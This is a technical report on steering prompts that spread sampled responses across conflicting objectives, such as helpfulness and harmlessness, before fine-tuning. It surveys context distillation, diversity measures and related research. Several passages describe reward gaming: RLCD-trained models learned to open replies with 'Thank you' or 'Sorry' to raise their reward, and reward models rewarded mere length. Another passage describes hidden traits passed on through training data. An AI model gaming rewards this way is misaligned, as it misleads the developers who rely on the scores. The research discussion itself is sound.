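# Spreading sampled responses across conflicting objectives with steering prompts that are removed before fine-tuning

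## The procedure in outline and the terms it uses

Developers usually want a language model's answers to do well on several objectives at once, and some of those objectives conflict. For example, the most helpful answer to a risky question is seldom the most harmless one. One way to teach a model a particular balance is to have it write many answers to the same question, select those that strike the balance best, and train the model further on them. This only works if the answers differ, and repeated answers from one model tend to be similar. To get more varied answers, the developer has the model answer under several different temporary instructions. The developer then scores the answers, selects among them, and trains the model on each selected answer paired with the user's question, without the temporary instruction.

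Suppose a user who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks whether they can also take ibuprofen for a sore back. Eight samples from the same model will probably all say that a short course is often fine, but that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys, so the user should check with a pharmacist. All eight would be moderately helpful and rather cautious, so a developer could not use them to find out whether a fuller answer would serve the user better or a more guarded one would be safer.

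Suppose the model answers the same question under four different instructions, with its weights unchanged. When told to be as cautious as it can, it writes a near-refusal that only sends the user to a pharmacist. When told to stick to the information in a package leaflet, it gives a guarded answer that only names the interaction. When told to weigh usefulness against risk, it gives a balanced answer that explains who is most at risk and mentions paracetamol as the usual alternative. When told to "answer as fully as you can", it gives doses, a maximum number of days, the blood tests a doctor might order, and a warning that adding a water tablet makes the combination worse.

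### The five steps

In this report, x is the user's prompt and y is a response. A steering prompt, s, is an instruction that sets a stance or style while the model writes and that the developer deletes before training. It usually sits in the system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation. When there are K steering prompts (s₁, s₂ and so on), sₖ is any one of them.

The model under training is called the policy, π. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in a given state (RLHF Book, *Appendix A Definitions*). For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of one), so the policy defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. Adding a steering prompt sₖ changes the distribution to π(y | x, sₖ) without changing the weights.

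1. Write the steering prompts, s₁ to the last.
2. For each user prompt x, sample responses y from π(y | x, sₖ) under every sₖ. These are the candidate responses.
3. Score each candidate on each objective. An objective score is a number from a reward model (a model trained to rate responses), from a judge (often another language model with a rubric) or from a test, such as running a piece of code.
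4. Select the candidates, or pairs of candidates, to train on.
5. Train the policy on (x, y), with sₖ deleted.

At step 5, only the plain prompt remains, which is x without any steering prompt, as the model will see it in use. Step 3 should also refer to the plain prompt. A near-refusal may follow "be as cautious as you can" exactly, but it should earn nothing for that, since the user never gave that instruction. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (Jiang, Marangola and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to robots. If the task is to open a drawer, any motion that opens it earns the full reward, even when the prompt was "pull the handle toward you".

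### Comparing candidates on two objectives

Invented scores for the ibuprofen question, out of ten, show how the comparison goes.

| Instruction while sampling | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None (eight samples) | 5 or 6 | 8 |
| As cautious as you can | 2 | 9 |
| Leaflet only | 5 | 9 |
| Weigh usefulness against risk | 7 | 7 |
| As fully as you can | 9 | 4 |

One response Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The leaflet answer dominates the near-refusal because it is equally harmless and more helpful. The Pareto front of a set consists of the responses that no other response in the set dominates. In the table, these are the leaflet answer, the balanced one, the very full one, and the plain samples that score 6 for helpfulness. Hypervolume measures how far the front reaches, using the area of score space that the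 set dominates relative to a fixed reference point. Moving along the front to gain on one objective always means losing on the other, and the developer has to decide which point is right because the scores don't determine it.

How often objectives conflict depends on the dataset. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted how often objectives favour different responses to the same question. In BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions, helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted on 53.83% of response pairs. In HelpSteer, a dataset about the quality of ordinary answers, the figure was 11.86% with three objectives and 17.94% with five.

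The conflict also shows in reward models. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares models trained on one objective with models trained on both, and finds that the mixed models often perform much worse than the specialised ones. However, on adversarial tests of helpfulness, which penalise answers that look helpful but are imprecise, the reward model trained only on harmlessness beat the one trained only on helpfulness. So the two objectives do not always conflict, and some candidates can improve on both.

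### The training methods

Step 5 can use any of the usual methods of fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that already works. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is a book-length introduction. Supervised fine-tuning raises log π(y | x), the log-probability of response y given prompt x, for each selected pair.

Preference optimisation works on two responses to the same prompt, a preferred y⁺ and a rejected y⁻, and makes y⁺ more probable relative to y⁻. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the quantity that training pushes up is

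log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)],

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. A later variant, SimPO, drops the frozen copy and compares average log-probabilities per token. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, chose it for the averaging, so that the model would not come to equate helpfulness with length.

Reinforcement learning samples and scores responses throughout training. The policy generates a batch of responses, each receives a score, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

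In all of these methods, deleting the steering prompt at step 5 creates a mismatch, because the response was sampled from π(y | x, sₖ) but training adjusts π(y | x). The importance ratio measures this mismatch. It is the response's probability under the plain prompt divided by its probability under the prompt it was sampled with. A ratio of 1/1000 means that the steering prompt made the response a thousand times more likely. The RLHF Book explains that data are strictly on-policy only if the current form of the model generated them, but that people who work on preference tuning use the term for anything generated by the same edition of the model. Responses sampled with steering prompts are on-policy in this looser sense, since the weights are the same, but off-policy if "the policy" means the model's behaviour under the plain prompt.

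### What the spread is for

The procedure spreads out the candidate responses, but the policy trained on them need not be diverse. If the developer picks the balanced answer to every question and trains on those, the new model may well give eight near-identical balanced answers about ibuprofen. The procedure will still have worked, because the answers now cluster where the developer chose.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) aims for a policy whose trade-off can be adjusted later, so it puts the trade-off into every query as an instruction, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and leaves it there. The policy therefore has to learn the whole range of trade-offs. When steering prompts are removed before training, the developer instead sets the trade-off once, at step 4, and the user never sees the setting.

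A spread of candidates therefore lets the developer compare trade-offs in scored responses and choose among them, including trade-offs that plain sampling seldom reaches. Plain sampling can in principle produce any response, but if only one sample in ten thousand is a very full answer, getting one takes about ten thousand samples, which is too many to draw for each question.

Jiang and colleagues explain that choosing individual actions at random varies the details of what a policy does but mostly leaves its overall strategy alone, whereas rewording the prompt affects the whole attempt. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot arm told to "close the microwave" kept picking up a mug, apparently repeating behavior from a similar training task. When the instruction was changed to "push on the microwave door until it shuts", the arm closed the door, with no change to the weights. Most of their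 evidence comes from robot arms, so it applies to trade-offs in conversation only by analogy, but the mechanism is the same in that the whole output depends on the prompt.

### Where the parts come from

The procedure has no standard name, and people who have built something close to it use different names. Developers can assemble it from established parts.

The deletion comes from context distillation, which means training a model to behave without an instruction as it behaves with it. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced the technique at the AI company Anthropic. They had a prompt of 4,600 words, made up of fourteen fictional conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, and it made their models better behaved. It also took up room in the context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take in at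 once. So they trained the model to do without it, minimising

KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X) ),

where C is the prompt, X is text from a large corpus, p₀ is the original model and p the one in training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it reaches zero when the new model without the prompt predicts exactly what the old one predicted with it.

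Distillation differs from fine-tuning on the prompt. In an example from Askell and colleagues, a model shown the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on that list learns that such lists exist but doesn't immediately predict 64. Distillation aims at the first effect. On many of their tests, though not all, the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one, and human raters preferred the prompted one only about 53% of the time. Their work also suggests that a steering prompt can convey more than it spells out, since none of the fourteen conversations in their prompt showed the assistant resisting a harmful request, yet models given the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour.

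*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) gave the technique the form that step 5 uses. A model samples a response under a detailed prompt, and the same model is then fine-tuned to give that response under a plainer one. On ten language tasks, the model scored 9.0 without instructions and 43.4 with them on Rouge-L, a measure of overlap with reference answers. After distillation it scored 34.7 without instructions, so it kept most of the benefit. Snell, Klein and Zhong also distilled several prompts at once by adding up the losses. Doing that with contradictory steering prompts would teach the policy the mixture, cautious in one sample and expansive in the next, so step 4 has to come between sampling and training.

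Context distillation has since become a common tool. Meta, for example, used it for safety training in Llama 2. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, describes a version in which the model writes responses without the prompt and is then trained to bring its token probabilities closer to those of a copy that sees the prompt. On medical questions, a small Llama model answered 59.4% correctly without a system prompt, 66.4% with one, and 76.3% after distillation, with the prompt removed.

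Researchers have separately used varied system prompts to sample responses for preference data. In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) collected 255,864 responses from a pool of 17 models, adding a randomly chosen principle to the system prompt for each response to make the responses differ. GPT-4 then scored every response on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) varied the prompt because two samples from one prompt are often too alike to rank reliably.

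The remaining part is multi-objective selection. Li and colleagues generated varied candidate responses by blending, in different proportions, models trained on different objectives. The blended models then criticised and rewrote the responses, and only those that beat both original answers on every objective were kept. Li and colleagues call such a response "Pareto-optimal", which is a stricter requirement than being on a Pareto front. The new pairs used for DPO therefore had no conflicting labels.

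Huang and colleagues' method is the closest to the whole procedure. Their model writes several candidates, scores them itself on two objectives, writes an improved version, and trains on pairs in which the safer or more honest response wins and helpfulness only breaks ties. The training prompt is x alone. The method makes limited use of steering prompts. For harmlessness against helpfulness, they got varied responses by sampling at a high temperature, which makes sampling more random. For honesty against helpfulness, this gave responses too similar to use, so they swapped in a different system prompt with probability 0.5. On honesty questions, a Llama model's score then rose from 6.30 to 7.75 out of ten for honesty and from 7.75 to 7.83 for helpfulness. These gains come from the entire pipeline, including rewriting and filtering, and the swapped prompt may account for little of them.

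Reinforcement learning also has versions of this procedure. In *P^2O*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sample solutions to hard mathematics problems under evolved prompts and compute the update on the original question. They classify this as context distillation, while Jiang and colleagues use the term exploration. Both groups use a single measure of success, so neither has to choose among trade-offs.

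Responses still reflect a steering prompt after it is deleted from the training data. A policy that trains on them can therefore learn to behave, under the plain prompt, in ways that the steering prompt asked for or implied. Such behaviour is called an inherited trait when the developer did not want it.

Reading the selected responses may not reveal such a trait, because training text can pass on a trait without showing any visible sign of it, which is called subliminal learning. One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, which reverses the deletion in step 5. The developer keeps an instruction in the training prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, so that the model shows the trait less when the instruction is absent.

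## Measuring how far sampled responses cluster, and ways to spread them

Steering prompts can leave inherited traits in the fine-tuned model, so they are worth using only if plain sampling fails to cover the trade-off between objectives. It often does, and a developer can measure how much of the trade-off is missed before choosing a remedy.

### Why repeated samples cluster

Clustering is easiest to see on questions where the ideal spread of answers is known. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of the replies, and when they ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52%. When they asked it to output A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it output A every time, and when they swapped the probabilities, it output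 B every time.

Much of this comes from the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Jang and colleagues measured the error as total-variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and runs from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). For OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published every training stage, the mean error rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Extra training on data other than instructions did not raise the error. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on trillions of extra tokens without instruction tuning, had an error of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for its base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version.

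One cause of this clustering is the preference data. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that annotators systematically favour familiar text, a tendency it calls typicality bias. Training on their judgements makes the most familiar answer even more likely. For the ibuprofen question, that answer is the short warning that ends by mentioning the pharmacist.

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow the answers too. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families write stories and another model label each story's genre, location, main character's name and five other attributes. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models mostly wrote less varied ones. In the researchers' own training runs, models that fitted the fine-tuning examples more closely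 also became less varied.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an analysis that instead attributes the loss of diversity to preference optimisation. In that analysis, supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, the sampled answers all meant the same thing for 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. The studies use different measures, so it is still unclear how much each stage contributes, but the responses of a model that has been through every stage will probably cluster.

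The chat format also makes responses cluster. Assistants receive each question inside a template of special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) compared the full template with the bare question on five instruction-tuned models and nine tasks, without changing the weights. The bare question gave more varied answers in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one story-completion task, a Llama 3 model's diversity score was 0.20 with the template and 0.38 without it. A developer could therefore sample without the template and restore it for training, much as they would remove a steering prompt. Unlike a steering prompt, though, leaving out the template does not push the answers towards either caution or fullness.

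Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace clustering to two faults in token probabilities, which they report across 14 models in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. The first is in the order of the tokens, because many that could begin a good answer rank below others that would ruin it. The second is in the shape of the distribution, because a few top tokens get nearly all the probability even when many others would do as well.

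Losses in coverage multiply along the response. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a limit for a simplified case in which valid tokens rank first and probability falls by a constant factor from each token to the next in rank. If almost every answer must be valid, the model can effectively cover at most about 1/2ᵐ of the valid answers, where m is the number of points at which more than one continuation is valid. With ten such points, that is about a thousandth.

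### Spread in wording and spread in scores

Most of these studies measure variety in wording or meaning. Yun and colleagues, for example, turn each response i into an embedding eᵢ, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They average 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of responses to the same prompt. Self-BLEU, another common measure, reflects how many word sequences the responses share.

Neither measure shows whether the responses cover the trade-off. Five paraphrases of "a short course is usually fine, but ask your pharmacist" may differ in nearly every word and still get the same scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. And deleting the one sentence about kidney damage from a full answer barely changes its wording, but may lower its harmlessness score by several points. The developer therefore has to measure spread in the objective scores.

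### Measures of spread in scores

The following scores are invented for responses to another risky question, with helpfulness first and harmlessness second. Four plain samples score (5, 8), (5.5, 8), (5, 8.5) and (5.5, 7.5). Four samples under different steering prompts score (9, 3), (7.5, 6.5), (5.5, 8) and (2, 9.5). The helpfulness of response i is aᵢ and its harmlessness is bᵢ.

With the reference point at (0, 0), each response covers a rectangle of area aᵢbᵢ, and the hypervolume is the area that all the rectangles cover together. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, use this quantity to train several policies that jointly cover the Pareto front. For two rectangles, it is

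a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − min(a₁, a₂) · min(b₁, b₂),

where the last term removes the overlap. Only two of the plain samples are non-dominated, (5.5, 8) and (5, 8.5), and the other two add no area. The plain set therefore has a hypervolume of 44 + 42.5 − 40 = 46.5.

For more than two responses, it is easier to sort the non-dominated ones by rising helpfulness, set a₀ = 0, and add up vertical strips:

hypervolume = Σᵢ (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) · bᵢ.

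For the steered set, this gives 2 × 9.5 + 3.5 × 8 + 2 × 6.5 + 1.5 × 3 = 64.5.

A simpler measure is the number of non-dominated responses, which is the size of the Pareto front. It is 2 for the plain set and 4 for the steered set.

The determinant of the covariance matrix measures how widely the scores scatter in two dimensions:

det = Var(a) · Var(b) − Cov(a, b)².

If we average by dividing by the number of responses, the result is 0.0625 × 0.125 − 0.0625² ≈ 0.004 for the plain set and 6.875 × 5.8125 − 5.8125² ≈ 6.2 for the steered set.

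All three measures favour the steered set here, but two further sets show where they go wrong.

| Responses | Hypervolume | Non-dominated | Determinant | Sum of variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 46.5 | 2 of 4 | 0.004 | 0.19 |
| Steered | 64.5 | 4 of 4 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| (8, 2), (6, 4), (4, 6), (2, 8) | 40 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 10 |
| The same four and (1, 1) | 40 | 4 of 5 | 41 | 13.1 |

The responses in the third row are well spread, but their two scores always add up to ten, so they lie on a straight line and the determinant is zero. The determinant can also be written as Var(a) · Var(b) · (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. The more consistently a gain on one objective comes with a loss on the other, the closer ρ gets to −1, which shrinks the determinant. In the steered set, the correlation makes the determinant 85% smaller than the product of the variances. But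 adding a worthless response at (1, 1) to the third row raises the determinant from 0 to 41. Both effects matter to a developer who uses the determinant as a filter, as Huang and colleagues do in SPA.

The worthless response adds nothing to the hypervolume, but hypervolume depends on quality as well as spread. The tight plain cluster has a hypervolume of 46.5 and the well-spread line only 40, because the plain responses score better on the two objectives taken together. Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. Moving that point to (5, 5) means treating any score below 5 as unacceptable. The steered set then has a hypervolume of 4.5 and the plain set 1.5, and the extreme responses (9, 3) and (2, 9.5) add nothing.

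The count of non-dominated responses doesn't measure how far apart the responses are. Four responses with identical scores count as four, since none of them dominates another.

*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports hypervolume alongside sparsity and spacing, two measures of the gaps between neighbouring points on a front. Hypervolume and the sum of the two variances are a reasonable pair for comparing ways of sampling, because the sum shows whether the responses differ in score and hypervolume shows whether those differences are useful.

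### Why equal rewards stall GRPO

Clustering does direct damage in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, gives each a single reward rᵢ, and computes an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The update raises or lowers each response's probability in proportion to Aᵢ. If every response in the group earns the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing. Only GRPO's penalty for drifting away from a reference model still acts. *PRISM* (2026) describes the result in practice: the feedback comes from repeated variants of one solution, and improvement stalls.

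Nearly equal rewards cause a different problem. If the reward is the average of the two scores, the four plain samples earn 6.5, 6.75, 6.75 and 6.5. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this quarter-point difference into advantages of about −1, 1, 1 and −1, as large as a real difference in quality would produce. If the scorer's error is also about a quarter of a point, the policy learns from noise in the scores.

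Responses can also be spread across the trade-off and still earn the same reward. The four responses on the line all average 5, so they give GRPO no training signal unless the developer weights one objective more than the other.

### Higher temperature

Temperature is the first remedy to try, because changing it takes no extra work. The sampler divides each token's logit (the model's raw score for that token) by the temperature T before turning the logits into probabilities, so a higher T brings the probabilities closer together.

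With two options, the log-odds equal the gap between their logits divided by the sampling temperature T. Jang and colleagues found gaps of more than 14 on some of their targets. A 70:30 split needs log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, so T would have to be about 17 for those targets, but the interface they used allows at most 2.

Where smaller gaps make temperature effective, raising it also makes bad tokens more likely. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tuned temperature together with several filters that drop improbable tokens, and chose the most diverse setting that kept at least 80% of the output valid. Embedding diversity was between 0.25 and 0.33. When they instead restricted the first two steps of each response to tokens that a judge model had marked as valid, diversity reached 0.40. Results varied between runs by about 0.11 to 0.15 in either direction, so the differences between the filters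 may mean little. Even so, the test suggests that varied, valid answers were available but that filtering by probability excluded them.

Randomness accumulates over long responses. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO*, point out that if each token has a probability of at least p of departing from a line of reasoning, at most (1 − p)ᵗ of the responses still follow it after t tokens. If p is 1%, at most 13% still follow it after 200 tokens. When they raised the temperature to 1.5 in GRPO training on mathematics, training was unstable and accuracy fell in the later stages.

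Raising the temperature also can't target a particular kind of response. It makes very full answers, near-refusals and plain mistakes all more likely. Still, it gave Huang and colleagues enough variety for one of their two pairs of objectives, so a developer should measure how much variety it produces before writing any steering prompts.

### Several answers in one call

Verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues' method, prompts the model to write several responses at once and state a probability for each. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build alignment data, lists it as a way to construct candidates.

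Tests by Jang and colleagues show why asking for a whole distribution in one call can work. When they asked for one draw per call, the results missed the stated distributions by 0.52 on average. When they asked for the whole distribution at once, as a list of examples or as probabilities, the error was 0.03. On 100 opinion-survey questions, asking for the distribution of answers gave an error of 0.22 against real survey results, compared with 0.46 for the usual method of having the model answer as one simulated person at a time. Their version did about as well as verbalized sampling on these questions.

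These are short answers from a fixed list, however, and writing several full responses is harder. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closer to that task in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, which uses open-ended questions. They found that asking for all the answers in one prompt gave a more diverse set than asking for one or two at a time. Springer and colleagues also got more varied stories by asking for several in one context, but the base models' stories were still more varied.

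The method needs few calls because each one yields several candidates. But each answer after the first depends on the answers before it, which won't be in the policy's context when it is deployed, so the developer has to split the list and train on each answer as if it stood alone.

The stated probabilities describe how typical a response is, not how it scores on the objectives. An improbable answer to the ibuprofen question might be unusually full, or it might be written in verse. A developer can target the objectives by asking for answers "from the most cautious to the fullest", but that request is itself a steering prompt.

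### Other models as samplers

Another model will often answer the same question differently. Liu and colleagues measured this on 18 open models using diversity coverage, which is the total quality of the distinct answers in a set divided by the highest total a set of that size could reach. On prompts from real users, the best single model reached 23.8%. Choosing the best model for each prompt with hindsight reached 33.0%, and a classifier trained to choose in advance reached 26.3%. Most of the potential gain therefore depends on knowing which model suits which question, which requires sampling from all of them.

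Xu and colleagues used a smaller model from the same family, reasoning that small models, although less accurate, vary more in how they approach a problem. In 64 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the share of distinct final answers was 0.576 for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.476 for one with 14 billion.

An 8-billion-parameter model learned by GRPO from responses written by the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the larger model's own responses gradually replaced these over the first half of training. Its accuracy was 23.8% on AIME 2024, against 15.0% with ordinary GRPO, and 61.5% on MATH-500, a larger set of problems, against 57.3%.

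When Xu and colleagues filtered the small model's responses until they were no more diverse than the large model's, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 14.7%, so the diversity seems to be responsible for the gain. When they used only the small model's responses throughout, accuracy rose quickly at first, then levelled off and declined. They attribute this to the growing distance between the fixed small model and the improving large one.

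A small model takes little compute to run, and the developer can reuse its responses in several training runs. But the developer can't use it to target a particular part of the trade-off. Its responses vary in their solutions and errors, which is useful when a checker can mark the final answer, but this variety gives no reason to expect more cautious or fuller advice. A developer could add a model known for its caution to the pool, but the answers would also have that model's style and gaps in knowledge.

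### A sampling head that the developer discards

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *R²PO*, build the variation into the model for training and remove it afterwards, much as a developer deletes a steering prompt. They attach a small two-layer network, the rollout head, which shifts the logits:

sampling policy = softmax(f(H) + g(H)), final policy = softmax(f(H)),

where H is the model's internal state, f its usual output layer and g the rollout head.

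Training alternates between two stages. The first stage trains only g and scores each response 1/k, where k is the number of responses in its group with the same reward, so responses with rarer rewards score higher. The second stage keeps g fixed and uses it to help sample responses, then trains the rest of the model on them with GRPO.

A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters scored 45.6% on MATH-500 this way, compared with 42.2% with ordinary GRPO. Variety rose modestly. Wang and colleagues grouped 64 answers at a time by meaning and found an average of 2.71 clusters, up from 2.52 with ordinary GRPO.

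More than half of the improvement on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, came from the training schedule, and the reward for rarity does not explain the rest. Ordinary GRPO scored 80.74%, and alternating between parts of the model without any extra head scored 82.18%. Adding a head trained for rarity raised the score to 83.17%, but a head trained on the ordinary reward did slightly better, at 83.55%.

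The head adds 8 to 10% more parameters during training and none when the model is in use. The rarity reward cannot direct responses towards a chosen objective, because it favours unusual rewards of any kind. It also suits only rewards with a few possible values. With finely graded scores, almost every response has a unique reward, so almost all get the same rarity reward of 1/1. Wang and colleagues note that other rewards could train the head, so a developer could presumably make one head for caution and another for fullness, but would have to train each separately.

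Other recent methods build lasting variation into the model. *PRISM* trains a model to produce different kinds of solution through a controllable sampling interface, and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) does so with special tokens that each select a mode of answering. Both require training before the developer can sample any candidates.

### Steering by activations or by prompts

Activation steering can aim. The developer collects pairs of examples, one showing a trait and one showing its opposite, and records the model's internal activations for each. The average difference gives a vector v, and while the model writes, the developer adds it to the hidden state h:

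h ← h + λv,

where λ sets the strength. It works like a dial, whereas an instruction has no such continuous setting.

In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) compared activation steering with prompting as ways to generate training data for models that detect unfaithfulness to a source, toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy. They generated examples of each fault either with a steered OLMo-2 model, using 128 pairs for each steering vector, or with an adversarial prompt.

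The best steered data gave a better detector than the prompted data for three of the four faults, but no steering setting beat prompting for toxicity. Only 29 of the 112 settings across all four faults beat prompting. Comparing the best results also favors activation steering, because it takes the best of 28 steered runs for each fault but only one prompted run.

Stronger steering usually made the responses less varied as a set and less coherent. One strong vector therefore moves the responses together, so a developer who wants to spread them out needs several vectors or several strengths. This requires access to the model's internals, a set of paired examples for each direction, and a search for a strength that moves the responses without garbling them.

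A steering prompt takes a sentence or two to write, adds a few input tokens per sample, and works through any interface that accepts a system prompt. The developer can use it to name the part of the trade-off they want, although the model may overshoot or fall short. None of the experiments with small models, sampling heads or activation steering measured coverage of two conflicting objectives, so there is no direct comparison on hypervolume. The case for trying steering prompts before those methods is that they need little effort and few extra tokens, and can target a chosen part of the trade-off.

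In tests by Jang and colleagues, an instruction moved GPT-4o's answer from A to B without producing a mixture, so a prompt can shift a cluster without widening it. On the survey questions, varying the wording and the order of the options from call to call reduced the error by 21%, mostly because it made the answers vary. Eight samples under "be as cautious as you can" will probably all be near-refusals, so a developer is likely to cover more of the trade-off by taking one sample from each of eight different prompts.

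## Writing the steering prompts

Sampling one response from each of several prompts helps only if the prompts steer the responses towards different parts of the trade-off. A prompt can do this by setting a stance, meaning what the response should prioritise, or a style, such as length, tone or format.

Stance prompts are usually a better choice than style prompts because they act on the content that the objective scores measure. A model told to put safety first will probably leave out the ibuprofen doses. A model told to write three short bullet points may leave out the doses too, but it may just as easily leave out the warning about kidney damage, so the effect on the scores is unpredictable. Every answer selected from the bullet-point prompt also teaches the policy to write bullet points. Style prompts make sense when style is an objective, for example when the developer wants to balance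 detail against brevity.

### Paired prompts in RLCD

In 2023, Yang and colleagues developed RLCD, the fullest precedent for contrasting prompts, on the base model LLaMA. They wrote a positive prompt that encouraged an attribute, such as helpfulness, and a negative prompt that encouraged its opposite. The two differed by a few words in brackets just before the model's response. For helpfulness, these were "giving a helpful response" and "giving an unhelpful response". They also attached the opposite description to the assistant's earlier turns to sharpen the contrast.

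Yang and colleagues had the model generate one response under each prompt and automatically labeled the response from the positive prompt as better, without having a person or judge compare the two. They then trained a preference model on these pairs and used its scores as the reward in PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

They did this for harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines, with about 40,000 starting prompts each. For harmlessness, they wrote 16 pairs of phrases and drew one pair at random each time. Helpfulness had one pair, and outlines had three.

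They compared RLCD with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and context distillation. In RLAIF, the model writes both responses under the same prompt, and a language model judges which is better. Their version of context distillation used supervised fine-tuning on only the positive prompt's responses. They also tested a variant of RLCD that kept the contrasting prompts but let a language model relabel the pairs. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the RLCD model's answer. The trained model always had 7 billion parameters, while the model that produced the data had 7 or 30 billion.

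| RLCD compared with | Data from | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 7B | 84.8 | 85.4 | 78.5 |
| Context distillation | 7B | 69.7 | 89.5 | 71.8 |
| RLCD with a judge's labels | 7B | 86.0 | 86.3 | 88.8 |
| RLAIF | 30B | 60.3 | 47.8 | 35.9 |
| Context distillation | 30B | 64.5 | 74.9 | 62.2 |
| RLCD with a judge's labels | 30B | 54.6 | 47.3 | 36.4 |

Human raters also clearly favoured RLCD over RLAIF with the 7B data. With the 30B data, they rated the two almost equal on helpfulness, at 4.51 to 4.49 (the two scores add up to nine). They compared 200 pairs of answers for each test.

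Taking labels from the prompt worked well at 7B because a base model that small could write a good and a bad answer more reliably than it could tell them apart. The labels were still noisy. On harmlessness, the 7B preference model agreed with human judgements only 52.4% of the time, although the one trained on RLAIF's labels did worse, at 35.6%. Most of the advantage over a judge's labels had disappeared at 30B, and today's judges are far stronger than the one used there.

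A developer choosing among trade-offs still needs a scorer, because the prompt's label indicates which response should be more harmless but not how much less helpful it is. The prompt can also fail. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) scored pairs that a Llama 2 model had written under contrasting prompts. Most pairs, but not all, came out in the intended order, and GPT-4's judgments matched that order more often as the score rose.

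### Matching the wording

Yang and colleagues say the two prompts in a pair should differ strongly on the target attribute but otherwise look as similar as possible, so that the responses differ little in anything else. In their experience, a small hint was enough to produce a clear contrast, so they advise focusing more on matching the wording than on strengthening the contrast.

When their harmlessness prompts mentioned politeness, the trained model soon began opening most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", which raised its reward, so they removed many of the mentions. In another experiment, the prompts asked only for harmlessness. GPT-4 judged the resulting model less harmful than the alternatives, but the model's answers often had nothing to do with the conversation. Even a cautious steering prompt should therefore ask the model to answer the question.

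Even when the prompts match, the responses can differ in length. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, the untrained LLaMA model answered "An alkaline battery", while the RLCD model wrote a long paragraph. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained a reward model on RLCD's helpfulness pairs and found a correlation of 0.67 between the model's scores and response length. PPO with this reward raised the average length from 59 to 94 tokens. Only 27% of the gain in reward remained when responses from before and after training were compared at similar lengths.

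They then replaced the learned reward with one that measured only length. Simulated raters preferred the resulting model to the starting model 64% of the time, about the same as the 63% for the learned reward. Choosing the longest of eight samples from the starting model won only 52% of the time, so the raters were not simply favoring longer responses. Still, the learned reward evidently added little beyond what a length target could provide. Balancing the pairs by length did not solve the problem, as the correlation fell only to 0.62.

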